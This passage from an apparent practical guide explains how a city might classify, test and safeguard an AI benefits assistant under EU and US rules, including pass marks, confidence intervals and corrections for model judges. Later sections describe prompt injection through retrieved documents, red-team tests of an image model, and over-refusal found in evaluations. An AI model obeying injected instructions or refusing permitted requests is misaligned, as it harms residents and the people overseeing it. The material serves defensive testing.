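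The main change was a delay to the high-risk duties, most of which had been due in August 2026. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The amended text gives these dates:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | The duties in Article 50 to disclose and mark AI output |
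| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; marking by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The new bans cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law by putting a system on the market for that purpose, or by failing to take reasonable precautions when users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its system. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make this material. An assistant that produces only text is unlikely to raise the issue, but the city should check that no image feature is switched on.

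Article 50 matters more to the city. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system by their first interaction with it, unless this is obvious. The provider must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. A lasting mark is much easier to attach to an image file than to a paragraph that a resident copies into an email. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, says that older systems got extra time only for the marking. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from a law firm, notes that the European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 and that a voluntary code of practice covers marking.

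The Omnibus also made some fairness tests easier to do legally. To find out whether disabled residents get worse answers, for example, the city might need health data, which EU law protects strictly. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect bias. The amended Act extends this permission to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk. According to AKOS, they may use the data only when it is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough.

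### High-risk systems and who answers for them

Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A stand-alone system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, unless it is exempt because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and so poses no significant risk. Systems that profile people are not exempt.

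The provider decides whether its own system is high-risk, so the EU has the same problem with self-classification as any company. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before release, show it to authorities on request, and enter the system in a public EU database. However, the Omnibus removed two items from the database entry, including the summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. Outsiders can still see which exemption a provider has claimed, but not its reasoning. This saves providers a little work but makes doubtful claims harder for journalists or a tenants' group to challenge.

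The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how authorities might judge these claims. The guidelines aren't binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Under the draft, a system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including advertising, instructions and technical documents. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't protect a provider whose examples or marketing encourage them.

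The city may well be both provider and deployer. Under the Act, an organisation is a provider if it has a system developed for it, even by a contractor, and puts that system into service under its own name. If the city instead bought a finished assistant from a company, it could still take on the provider's duties later. According to the draft guidelines, this happens when a deployer changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, or substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.

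### Federal agencies and Colorado

No comparable general law exists in the United States, but the federal government has set rules for its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, agencies must test it under conditions that reflect its real use and plan how to reduce the risks. They must also complete an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using any high-impact AI that did not meet these rules.

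An agency often can't inspect a supplier's model or its training data. The memorandum addresses this problem, which the city will face too. In such cases, the agency must test the system another way, such as by sending it questions and examining the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and obtaining the results.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must give written reasons specific to the system. Pilots can also be exempt if they are limited in scale and duration. New York City's MyCity chatbot was never subject to these rules, but it shows why they are useful, because it was called a pilot but had no limit on its scale or duration.

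The memorandum doesn't bind cities or private companies, and state law can change quickly. In 2024 Colorado passed an AI law that required reasonable care from developers and deployers of high-risk systems, as well as annual impact assessments. The legislature replaced it before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, according to *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

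The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, and relies mainly on disclosure and record-keeping. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says people who receive an adverse decision can still correct wrong personal information and, in some cases, get a human to reconsider. They can't sue, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. EPIC also notes that many industries likely to use such tools are exempt.

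SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's note from May, warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay it. A team that designed its impact assessment around the 2024 law would have lost its legal reason for doing one, but would still have needed the assessment's information to decide what to test.

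### Version one: the assistant explains the rules

Suppose the city is in the EU and plans two versions of the assistant. The first only explains the rules, such as those on lodgers, so it probably isn't high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and this version doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility.

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples that accompanies the draft guidelines, supports this reading, though only by analogy. In the closest example, a support tool can explain a loan application, and even tell applicants how particular answers might affect their chances, without being high-risk, as long as it plays no part in the credit assessment.

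This classification depends on how people use the assistant as well as on its software. In another of the Commission's examples, a case handler asks a chatbot legal questions about a particular person's claim for care benefits. The Commission considers that chatbot high-risk because its answers influence the decision. If the city let its officers use the assistant in this way, the assistant could become high-risk with no change to its code.

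Even for the first version, the city is legally required to take measures to improve its staff's understanding of AI, tell residents that they are talking to an AI system, and mark the output as AI-generated. If the assistant launches in 2027, these duties apply from its first day.

The city shouldn't use the legal category to judge how much harm the assistant could do. MyCity gave illegal advice, yet a chatbot like it would probably not have counted as high-risk in the EU either. Under the city's five questions, the first version is at least medium risk because the public uses it and nobody checks its answers. Residents might also mistake an explanation for a refusal, which is a good reason to treat it as high risk.

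### Version two: the assistant assesses eligibility

In the second version, residents enter their income, rent and household members. The assistant works out whether they qualify and sends a recommendation to a housing officer, who makes the decision.

This version is almost certainly high-risk. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and how much, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. The officer's involvement doesn't change this. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft guidelines, the Act requires human involvement in high-risk systems, but that involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. The exemptions are unlikely to apply, because in the Commission's exempt examples, which include tools that translate an application or summarise medical reports, the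 officer still does the evaluating.

A version that gives the estimate only to the resident is harder to classify. The lending example suggests it might not be high-risk. But an assistant that tells people on the city's behalf that they don't qualify is evaluating their eligibility in any ordinary sense, and if the estimate is wrong and they don't apply because of it, no officer will see the mistake. The city would be wise to treat this version as high-risk too.

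The second version adds the following duties:

| Duty under the AI Act | What it means for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The team lists the ways a wrong assessment could harm someone, reduces those risks, and repeats this throughout the product's life |
| Data (Article 10) | Test cases represent the households that actually apply, and the team looks for bias |
| Documents and logs (Articles 11 and 12) | The team writes technical documentation before release, and the system records events automatically |
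| Instructions (Article 13) | Officers receive the system's accuracy figures and known weaknesses |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | A trained officer can understand, reject or override a recommendation |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | The system is accurate enough for its purpose and resists tampering |
| Conformity and registration (Articles 43 and 49) | The provider checks the system against the requirements, signs a declaration, and registers the system |
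| Fundamental rights (Article 27) | Before first use, the housing department assesses the effect on the people concerned and notifies the authority |
| Information for claimants (Articles 26 and 86) | Claimants learn that an AI system helped to assess them, and can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision |

Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet the technical requirements in light of their intended purpose. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy score for a benefits system, so the city would have to choose one and justify it.

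The launch date affects when these duties begin. If the city launches the second version in January 2028, they apply immediately. If it launches in spring 2027, before the high-risk rules start, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply because the assistant is for a public authority. It loses that extra time if it significantly changes the design after 2 December 2027. Software teams often replace models and add features within a few months, so the city shouldn't plan around the 2030 deadline.

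The American tests might give different answers for the same product. A recommendation that an officer usually follows would probably "materially influence" the decision under Colorado's law, although a city would have to check whether that law covers it. Whether the recommendation is also a "principal basis" for the decision under M-25-21 would depend on how much else the officer considers. If officers approve nearly every recommendation within seconds, it is hard to argue that their decisions had any other basis.

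As a simpler option, the assistant could explain the rules and then link to the city's ordinary benefits calculator. The calculator applies fixed rules that people wrote, and the draft guidelines confirm that not every automated decision-making system counts as AI under the Act. Residents would have to type in their own details, but the city would avoid most of the duties in the table, and the calculator, which is already reliable, would do the arithmetic instead of a language model.

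## Turning requirements into tests with pass marks

No law sets an accuracy figure for the city's assistant, so the city has to decide what counts as a wrong answer, how many it can accept, and how to check whether the assistant gives more.

### Writing the test

The team starts with the harms in its impact assessment, such as lost money and missed deadlines, because a requirement like "Answers must be accurate" doesn't describe a harm. From those harms, it can write a requirement that no more than 2% of answers be materially wrong, meaning that a resident who followed such an answer could lose money or a legal right.

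Next comes a scoring guide, which holds the instructions for the people who will read the answers. For the question "my son moved back in, do I lose money?", it might contain these entries:

| Score | Example |
|---|---|
| Good | Explains that another adult in the home can reduce the benefit, and links to the form for reporting a change |
| Minor fault | Gives the same facts, but in official language that is hard to follow |
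| Unhelpful | Tells the resident to phone the housing office, although the documents contain the answer |
| Materially wrong | States that an adult son makes no difference, or leaves out the duty to report the change |

The guide needs an "unhelpful" score because an assistant that told everyone to phone would never be wrong. The city should set a separate pass mark for unhelpful answers, perhaps at most 15%. The guide also has to define the denominator, which New York's technology office and its auditors were still arguing about two years after the MyCity chatbot's release.

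Before anyone relies on the guide, two officers score the same 50 answers separately. If they disagree about whether a missing exception is material, the guide is unclear, and they rewrite it and try again.

The team then collects two separate sets of questions. One is a random sample of what residents ask in phone calls, emails and the search box on the housing page. The other contains difficult cases that officers write, such as a household to which two rules apply at once, or a question about parking fines. The team uses the random sample to estimate how often the assistant will fail, and the difficult cases to find faults to fix. A percentage calculated from both sets together has no clear meaning, because the team could change it by adding more difficult cases. The team should also keep part of each set away from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the system prompt until the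 assistant answers those particular questions correctly.

Finally the team records the pass marks in a dated file, and only then runs the test.

### Measuring something people disagree about

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of a kind social scientists have worked on for over fifty years. Nobody can observe democracy or ideology directly, and people disagree about what the words mean. The same goes for "fair" or "harmful" output. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, adapt a framework that Adcock and Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. It has four levels:

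| Level | Wallach and colleagues' example: demeaning text | The city's "accurate answers" |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the term | Every social group and every idea of what demeans it | Whatever residents, officers and lawyers mean by accurate |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | The number of times a text uses certain patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, about named groups | An answer is materially wrong if it misstates a rule, omits an exception that applies, or gives an old rate |
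| Measurement instruments: the tools and procedures | Annotators, their guidelines and a rule for adding up the counts | Officers, the scoring guide and a rule for combining scores |
| Measurements | A score for each text | 6 materially wrong answers in 500 |

The framework separates two arguments that usually get mixed up, one about how a concept is defined and one about how it is scored. A tenants' group can't inspect the software that scores the answers, but it can criticise a one-page definition, just as it could criticise the written fairness requirements. If the definition exists only in the developers' scoring code, only the developers can argue about it. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from a vague concept to a measurement instrument without defining the concept in between. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping,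 relied on crowdworkers who had only a high-level definition, so each worker had to decide alone whether a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype.

Once scores exist, the framework has seven ways of asking whether they mean what the team thinks they mean. For the assistant, the questions might be:

- **Face validity:** does the guide look sensible to an officer who didn't help to write it?
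- **Content validity:** does the definition cover the most important ways of being wrong, and does the guide match the definition?
- **Convergent validity:** do the scores resemble those from another trusted method, such as a welfare lawyer's review of the same answers?
- **Discriminant validity:** do the scores differ from measures of other things? If long answers always score well, the guide may be measuring length.
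- **Hypothesis validity:** do the scores confirm what officers already know, for example that recently changed rules cause more mistakes?
- **Predictive validity:** do they predict events outside the test, such as confused phone calls?
- **Consequential validity:** what does the measuring itself cause? A strict pass mark on wrong answers may lead developers to make the assistant refuse too much.

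Many teams check only that their scores match a set of human labels, which Wallach and colleagues consider far too narrow. They support their framework with argument and examples, but report no experiment showing that teams build better tests with it. Using it would take a city little extra work, since most of the work is writing down a definition that the officers need anyway.

A harder problem is that nobody has used the assistant yet, so there are no real conversations with it to sample. Wallach and colleagues point out that replaying conversations from another chatbot doesn't solve this, because what people type depends on the answers they have just received. The city can take opening questions from its phone and email records, but not follow-ups. A program that simulates a resident could supply the follow-ups, if someone checks that it behaves like one. People also write to a chatbot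 differently from how they talk to an officer, so any error rate measured before release is provisional.

### From a written rule to test cases: ASSERT

On 2 June 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced ASSERT, an open-source tool that automates much of this work. Several of Wallach's co-authors helped to build it, and it begins with the step they call systematization. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes four stages. Suppose the city gives it the rule "explain the benefit rules, but don't tell residents whether they qualify":

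1. A language model expands the rule into a detailed definition, then into an editable list of permitted and forbidden behaviours. "You may qualify, and here is how to apply" might go on one side and "you don't qualify" on the other. Officers can correct the list before anything else happens.
2. The tool writes test cases, spread evenly over conditions that the developers choose, such as the resident's language or whether the question is hostile.
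3. It puts the cases to the assistant and records the passages retrieved and any tools used as well as the reply.
4. A model judge, which is a language model that scores another system's outputs, labels each record. It gives its reasons and cites the behaviour on the list that it applied.

Microsoft compared ASSERT with an in-house method that generated tests more directly from the same written intentions, across five behaviours and three models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. It also produced about half as many cases in which every model behaved the same way, which don't help to tell models apart. This is some evidence that careful definition improves a test, though the gain in coverage is modest and Microsoft chose both the baseline and the measures.

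In Microsoft's worked example, which used only five scenarios, a travel-planning agent refused too much in two (40%) and broke its policy in three (60%). These failures need opposite fixes, so averaging the two rates would have hidden the problem.

For the city, the tool's main limit is that its questions aren't a random sample of residents' questions. They belong with the difficult cases, where they can save officers many hours of writing. Microsoft warns that artificial conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and it warns against treating the results as a certificate of compliance.

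### Singapore's Starter Kit: the whole application and its parts

ASSERT needs someone to supply the rules to test. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) can help a team decide which rules it needs. IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and it released version 1.0 of these voluntary guidelines in January after consulting more than 60 companies. They cover five risks:

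| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions with approved answers; questions outside the subject, which the assistant should decline | Retrieval |
| Bias in decision making | Compare results between groups; change one detail, such as a name, and compare | Model, system prompt, input filters |
| Undesirable content | How often harmful content appears, how easily a user can get it, and whether harmless questions get refused | Filters, system prompt |
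| Data leakage | The same three measures, for sensitive information | Filters, system prompt |
| Adversarial prompts | Direct attacks by a user; instructions hidden in documents | Filters, system prompt |

An assistant that only explains rules makes no decisions, but changing one detail is still a suitable way to test the city's requirement on equal treatment. The last row of the table overlaps with red teaming.

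IMDA advises testing the whole application first, with all its safeguards in place, because residents will use it in that form. Testing the parts then helps to explain bad results. IMDA compares retrieval to an open-book exam, where a student can go wrong by opening the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one. To tell these errors apart, an officer marks the passages that each question requires. *Recall* is the share of the required passages that the search found, and *precision* is the share of the passages it found that were required. IMDA suggests improving recall first, because models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant passages, though too many of them can cause errors. Suppose the assistant gets 40 difficult questions wrong, and the search missed the necessary passage in 28 of them. A better model would do little for those 28, so the team should fix the search.

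Even when the whole application does well, its parts need testing. The assistant might retrieve useless passages about lodgers and still answer correctly because the model learned the rule in training. It would then keep giving the old rule after the city changed it. The team can check for this by removing the page on lodgers and asking about lodgers again. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's GovTech agency, automates this kind of test by removing one piece of information at a time and recording whether the model still gives an answer.

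IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 test questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Sets of that size are good for finding common faults but too small to show that an error rate is low.

### How much a sample proves

Suppose officers read the assistant's answers to 500 randomly chosen questions and find 6 that are materially wrong. That is 1.2%, below the pass mark of 2%. But another 500 questions might have produced 3 wrong answers, or 11, which is 2.2% and would fail the test.

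A confidence interval shows which true error rates are consistent with the result. The Wilson interval works well for small percentages. It contains every true rate *p* that differs from the observed 0.012 by at most 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500), where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Here the interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.6%, or between 28 and 130 materially wrong answers a day at 5,000 questions a day. The pass mark allows 100, which falls within that range, so the test hasn't shown whether the assistant meets the requirement.

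With 500 questions, the upper end of the interval falls below 2% only if 3 or fewer answers are wrong. If the rate stayed at 1.2%, the team would need about 1,200 questions. Asking the same 500 questions several times would not be enough. Repeats show whether answers vary between runs, but the team would learn much less about the assistant from five answers to one question about lodgers than from answers to five different questions.

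The language test from the start of this project has the same weakness. Its pass mark is 95% on 200 questions, and an assistant that scores exactly that in Spanish could have a true score of 91%.

A perfect score can mislead even more. Suppose the team runs 300 tests for privacy failures, such as an answer that reveals another person's details, and finds none. As with the 20-question demonstration, the system may still have failures that the tests missed. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1%. If the 300 tests resemble ordinary use, the result is therefore compatible with nearly 50 privacy failures a day. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure rule out rates above 3/*n*, so the city would need about 15,000 clean tests to rule out more than one failure a day.

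By the formula, detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. A footnote in the Starter Kit gives the number as roughly 10,000, but that many prompts would reveal such a fault only 63% of the time. The city therefore can't rely on testing alone for rare and serious failures. It is better to make them impossible, for instance by giving the assistant no access to residents' files.

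### When a model does the scoring

An officer who takes three minutes to check an answer would need 60 hours to check 1,200. A model judge can score them using far less staff time, but its mistakes distort the result in a predictable way.

Two numbers describe the judge. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good answers that it clears. Suppose these are 80% and 98%, and the judge flags 150 of 5,000 answers, or 3%. The flagged answers include some good ones, and the judge has missed some bad ones:

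flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the assistant, that is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3%. The 5,000 answers contain roughly 64 bad ones. The judge caught 51 of them, missed 13, and wrongly flagged 99 good answers. Using the uncorrected 3% would have failed the assistant, even though its estimated error rate is below the pass mark.

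The distortion reverses for a poor assistant. If 20% of its answers were bad, this judge would flag only 17.6% of all its answers. With these two error rates, the judge overstates the share of bad answers when the true share is below about 9% and understates it above that.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model judges and worked out a confidence interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In their simulations of a judge with error rates of 30% and 10%, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

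### Where the correction breaks down

The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of answers that both people and the judge have scored. When bad answers are rare, small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected error rate. If the judge's specificity is 97% instead of 98%, the corrected rate falls from 1.3% to zero. If it is 99%, the rate rises to 2.5%, above the pass mark. Below 97%, the formula gives a negative rate.

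Suppose officers label 200 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge clears 196 of the good and flags 80 of the bad. The interval from Lee and colleagues then runs from 0 to about 3.5%. This is wider than the interval from 500 answers that officers read themselves, even though the judge scored 5,000 answers.

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J and measures the quality of the judge. Here it is 0.78. For a judge that guesses at random, J is zero and the formula is undefined. As J shrinks, every error in the estimates grows in proportion to 1/J. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that epidemiologists have known about this problem since at least 2003, when Greiner showed that a corrected estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one.

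The formula also assumes that the judge is equally good on the calibration set and on the real answers. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the two sets contain different proportions of bad answers. It fails if the judge finds mistakes harder to spot in one set than in the other. Fiedler tested this with biology questions from a standard exam for language models. One judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used a single calibration for both models, one comparison wrongly indicated, with high confidence, that the more accurate model was worse.

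Whenever the city changes the model, old calibration figures might make a worse model look like an improvement, so officers need to label some of the new model's answers first. The city also needs 100 bad answers, and at an error rate of 1.3%, officers would have to read nearly 8,000 ordinary answers to find that many. They will probably take them from the difficult cases or from an early prototype, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the finished assistant's.

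*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. The study used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, and lists as a limitation its assumption that both rates hold across all the pairs.

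If officers are already labelling answers, they could skip the judge and estimate the error rate from their own labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when this is better. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, human labels alone gave a more precise result than any of seven calibrated judges, but on an easier benchmark a judge did better. For the assistant, the officers' labels alone are clearly better, because the judge's 2% rate of false alarms is larger than the error rate it is supposed to measure. With the same number of labels, the corrected estimate from the judge would have nearly three times the variance of the estimate from labels alone, even if the judge scored an unlimited number of answers.

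The judge is much better at finding bad answers than at estimating how many there are. About a third of the 150 answers it flags are bad, so officers who read them will find around 51 bad ones. They would have to read 4,000 randomly chosen answers to find as many. The city should therefore use officers' scores on a random sample for the pass mark, and use the judge to look for bad answers among thousands of others.

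### Agreement with which people?

When failures are rare, the percentage of answers on which a model judge agrees with people is almost useless as evidence that the judge works, though developers often cite it. The judge in the example agrees with the officers on 97.8% of answers, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 98.7%. A report on a judge should give sensitivity and specificity separately, or at least Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

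Automated judges do well when people have a clear rule to apply. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI, six people checked whether responses broke specific rules. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), compared with 88.9% agreement among the people themselves (kappa 0.76). Microsoft reports similar figures for ASSERT, with 80–90% agreement between judges and people and around 90% between people.

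Even then, the average can hide low agreement on some kinds of prompts. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested whether models would help with research misconduct, and three people checked 1,000 of the judged responses. Agreement, both among the people and between them and the judges, was lowest on prompts that disguised what the user wanted. The city's calibration set should therefore include plenty of questions in which the important fact is easy to miss, such as a son who "stays most nights".

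Judges agree with people much less on matters of taste or quality. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the average of three human raters for image generation, but below 0.2 for writing outreach messages and inventing acronyms. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges with people on 300 samples of model behaviour and found a correlation of 0.60 for how guarded a model was and 0.14 for how deferential it was. Averaging the scores for each model raised the correlation, so a judge may be good enough to compare two versions of an application even if it is unreliable on single answers.

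Agreement among several AI judges doesn't show that their scores match people's. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people rated legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the AI judges and only 0.09 among the people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each AI judge's scores correlated weakly with the average human score, between 0.16 and 0.33. The paper concludes that the AI judges share a pattern of their own. That may be right, but when people agree so little, their average is a poor target for any judge, so it is more useful to fix the scoring guide before deciding that the AI judges are at fault.

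A judge can match one group of people and not another, so a claim that it "agrees with humans" is ambiguous unless it names the group. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. The largest judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Carelessness doesn't explain the difference, because each crowdworker's ratings matched the other four's quite closely, at around 0.62. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, and a judge 64 times the size of the smallest one did not close the gap. Narayanan had only one suitable dataset, and the rating process may have contributed to the gap, since the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, rated twice and saw each other's first scores.

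Benefits officers should label whether the assistant's answers are correct, and residents should label whether they can understand them. The evidence file should record who the raters were. If the judge works in steps, such as by splitting an answer into claims and checking each one, the officers should check its final label. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains that most of the small decisions can be right while their combination is wrong.

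### Who chooses the pass mark

The 2% pass mark is a judgement. IMDA leaves the choice to each organisation and suggests comparisons such as how well people do the same job, how similar applications perform, and how well the previous version did. The city could put the same 500 questions to its phone officers and score their answers with the same guide. If they get 4% materially wrong, a 2% pass mark is easy to defend. But on a real call, an officer can notice that the caller is confused and ask another question. The assistant may also attract people who would otherwise have read an accurate leaflet, and for them the leaflet is the better comparison.

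An average gives all mistakes equal weight, so some failures need their own rule. IMDA recommends a pass mark of zero failures on known cases for illegal content and the most dangerous topics. Passing such a test shows only that the developers have fixed the cases they know about. Litmus, GovTech's testing service, has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke bad answers from government chatbots. Its default pass mark is 95% safe responses, but a single piece of harmful specialised advice requires an investigation whatever the overall score. The city might also require an investigation of any answer that tells a resident facing eviction to do nothing.

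The developers shouldn't choose these figures, since they want to finish the project and know which scores the assistant can reach. In the city, the head of housing is the obvious person to choose them, because that department will deal with the consequences and its head already has to sign before general release. Officers and a tenants' group should comment first, and the developers should explain what each option would cost to test. Everybody has to agree on the figures before the results arrive, because afterwards people will be tempted to move the pass mark to match the score.

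The head of housing must also decide how to treat an uncertain result. If the observed rate only has to be 2% or lower, an assistant with a true rate of 2.5% will pass a 500-question test about 29% of the time. If the upper end of the interval has to be below 2%, that assistant will almost never pass, but one with a true rate of 1.2% will pass only 15% of the time. With 2,000 questions, the 1.2% assistant would pass about 75% of the time. The stricter rule suits a public service because the city pays for extra testing to protect residents from an assistant that should have failed.

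IMDA allows a team to raise or lower a pass mark after the test if the team has evidence and records the reason. With 6 wrong answers in 500, the officers should read all six before discussing the percentage. If five contain last year's rates from the same outdated page, the team can correct the page and test again with new questions. If one answer to a resident is that there is no point in appealing, the city has a reason to add a stricter rule for appeals.

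## Building safeguards and testing them under attack

The team can fix some of the assistant's test failures by correcting a document. Others need a safeguard, such as when a resident pastes in a bank account number or somebody hides an instruction in a document that the assistant retrieves. The team then has to choose a safeguard, check that it works, and look for side effects.

### Four layers

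Microsoft's guidance for developers places safeguards in four layers: the model, the filters around it, the system prompt together with retrieval, and the interface. Applications on the same platform often share a model and filters, according to Microsoft, while each team designs its own system prompt, retrieval and interface. The city could start with one safeguard in each layer:

| Layer | Safeguard for the benefits assistant | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
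|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Choose a model whose supplier has trained it to refuse dangerous requests | Most plain requests for harmful material | Mistakes about the city's own rules; requests in disguise |
| Filters | Remove bank account numbers before the question reaches the model | Text with a recognisable pattern | A polite, fluent, wrong answer |
| System prompt and retrieval | Tell the model to answer only from the passages supplied | Many invented rules | Errors in the passages; a model that ignores the instruction |
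| Interface | Show a link to the source page under every answer | Mistakes that a doubtful resident checks | Mistakes that nobody checks |

A simpler model can be safer than a more powerful one. Microsoft's training page *Mitigate potential harms* advises developers to consider a simpler model for a narrow task. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were generally better at following users' instructions. That makes a model more useful, but it may also make it easier for a user to override the model's safety training with instructions.

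Many filters are classifiers, models that sort text into categories. According to Microsoft's 2024 guidance, *Content risk mitigation strategies with Azure AI*, the filters on its Azure cloud service rate both the user's text and the reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default they block anything of medium severity or higher. An answer that gives the wrong rule on lodgers falls into none of these categories. Developers had to switch on separate checks for prompt injection (text that tries to override the system's instructions) and for answers that the sources don't support. Microsoft also warned that the filters might work less well in some languages, so the city should test them in Spanish.

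The system prompt is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the model receives it in one text with the passages and the question and can't reliably separate the instructions from the rest. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to help a model distinguish trusted from untrusted text, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to assume that a model could produce any output if it receives untrusted text, and could reveal any private information in its input. This is another reason to keep residents' files out of the assistant's reach with ordinary access controls, which don't depend on how the model interprets text.

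A general warning in the interface that AI makes mistakes is easy to ignore, so Microsoft suggests marking the kinds of content a system often gets wrong, such as numbers. If tests show that the assistant is unreliable on payment rates, the page can highlight every rate and link to the official table. The interface can also show prewritten replies to certain questions. For example, a resident who mentions suicide can be shown a crisis number and text that a person has approved.

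Layered safeguards help most when they fail on different inputs. If a filter and a system prompt each miss one attack in ten, and the misses are unrelated, about one in a hundred gets past both. If both miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. The team can't find out which is true by testing each safeguard separately.

### Adding safeguards one at a time

Microsoft's tests of MAI-Image-1, a model that creates images from written descriptions, show how a team can build up the layers and test them together. The company launched the model in autumn 2025. Its developers had already removed violent images and child sexual abuse material from the training data, so that the model would be less likely to learn to produce them. Microsoft then tested it in five steps:

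1. The team switched off all the external safeguards and tried harmful prompts, including some written to get around the model's training. The model produced some harmful images.
2. The team switched on filters for prompts and images. These worked well overall but missed some borderline cases. A component that rewrites users' prompts before the model receives them reduced the risk further.
3. The team used Microsoft's own collection of adversarial prompts. A few of the resulting images needed a closer look, though most of those were mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors.
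4. The team tested the larger set of safeguards on a public benchmarking platform. The safeguards blocked additional images, and the ones that remained were highly ambiguous.
5. The team reviewed child safety and found that the model could include children when nobody had asked for them, for example in a picture of "people jumping on a trampoline". It made the filter more sensitive, which also blocked some harmless images.

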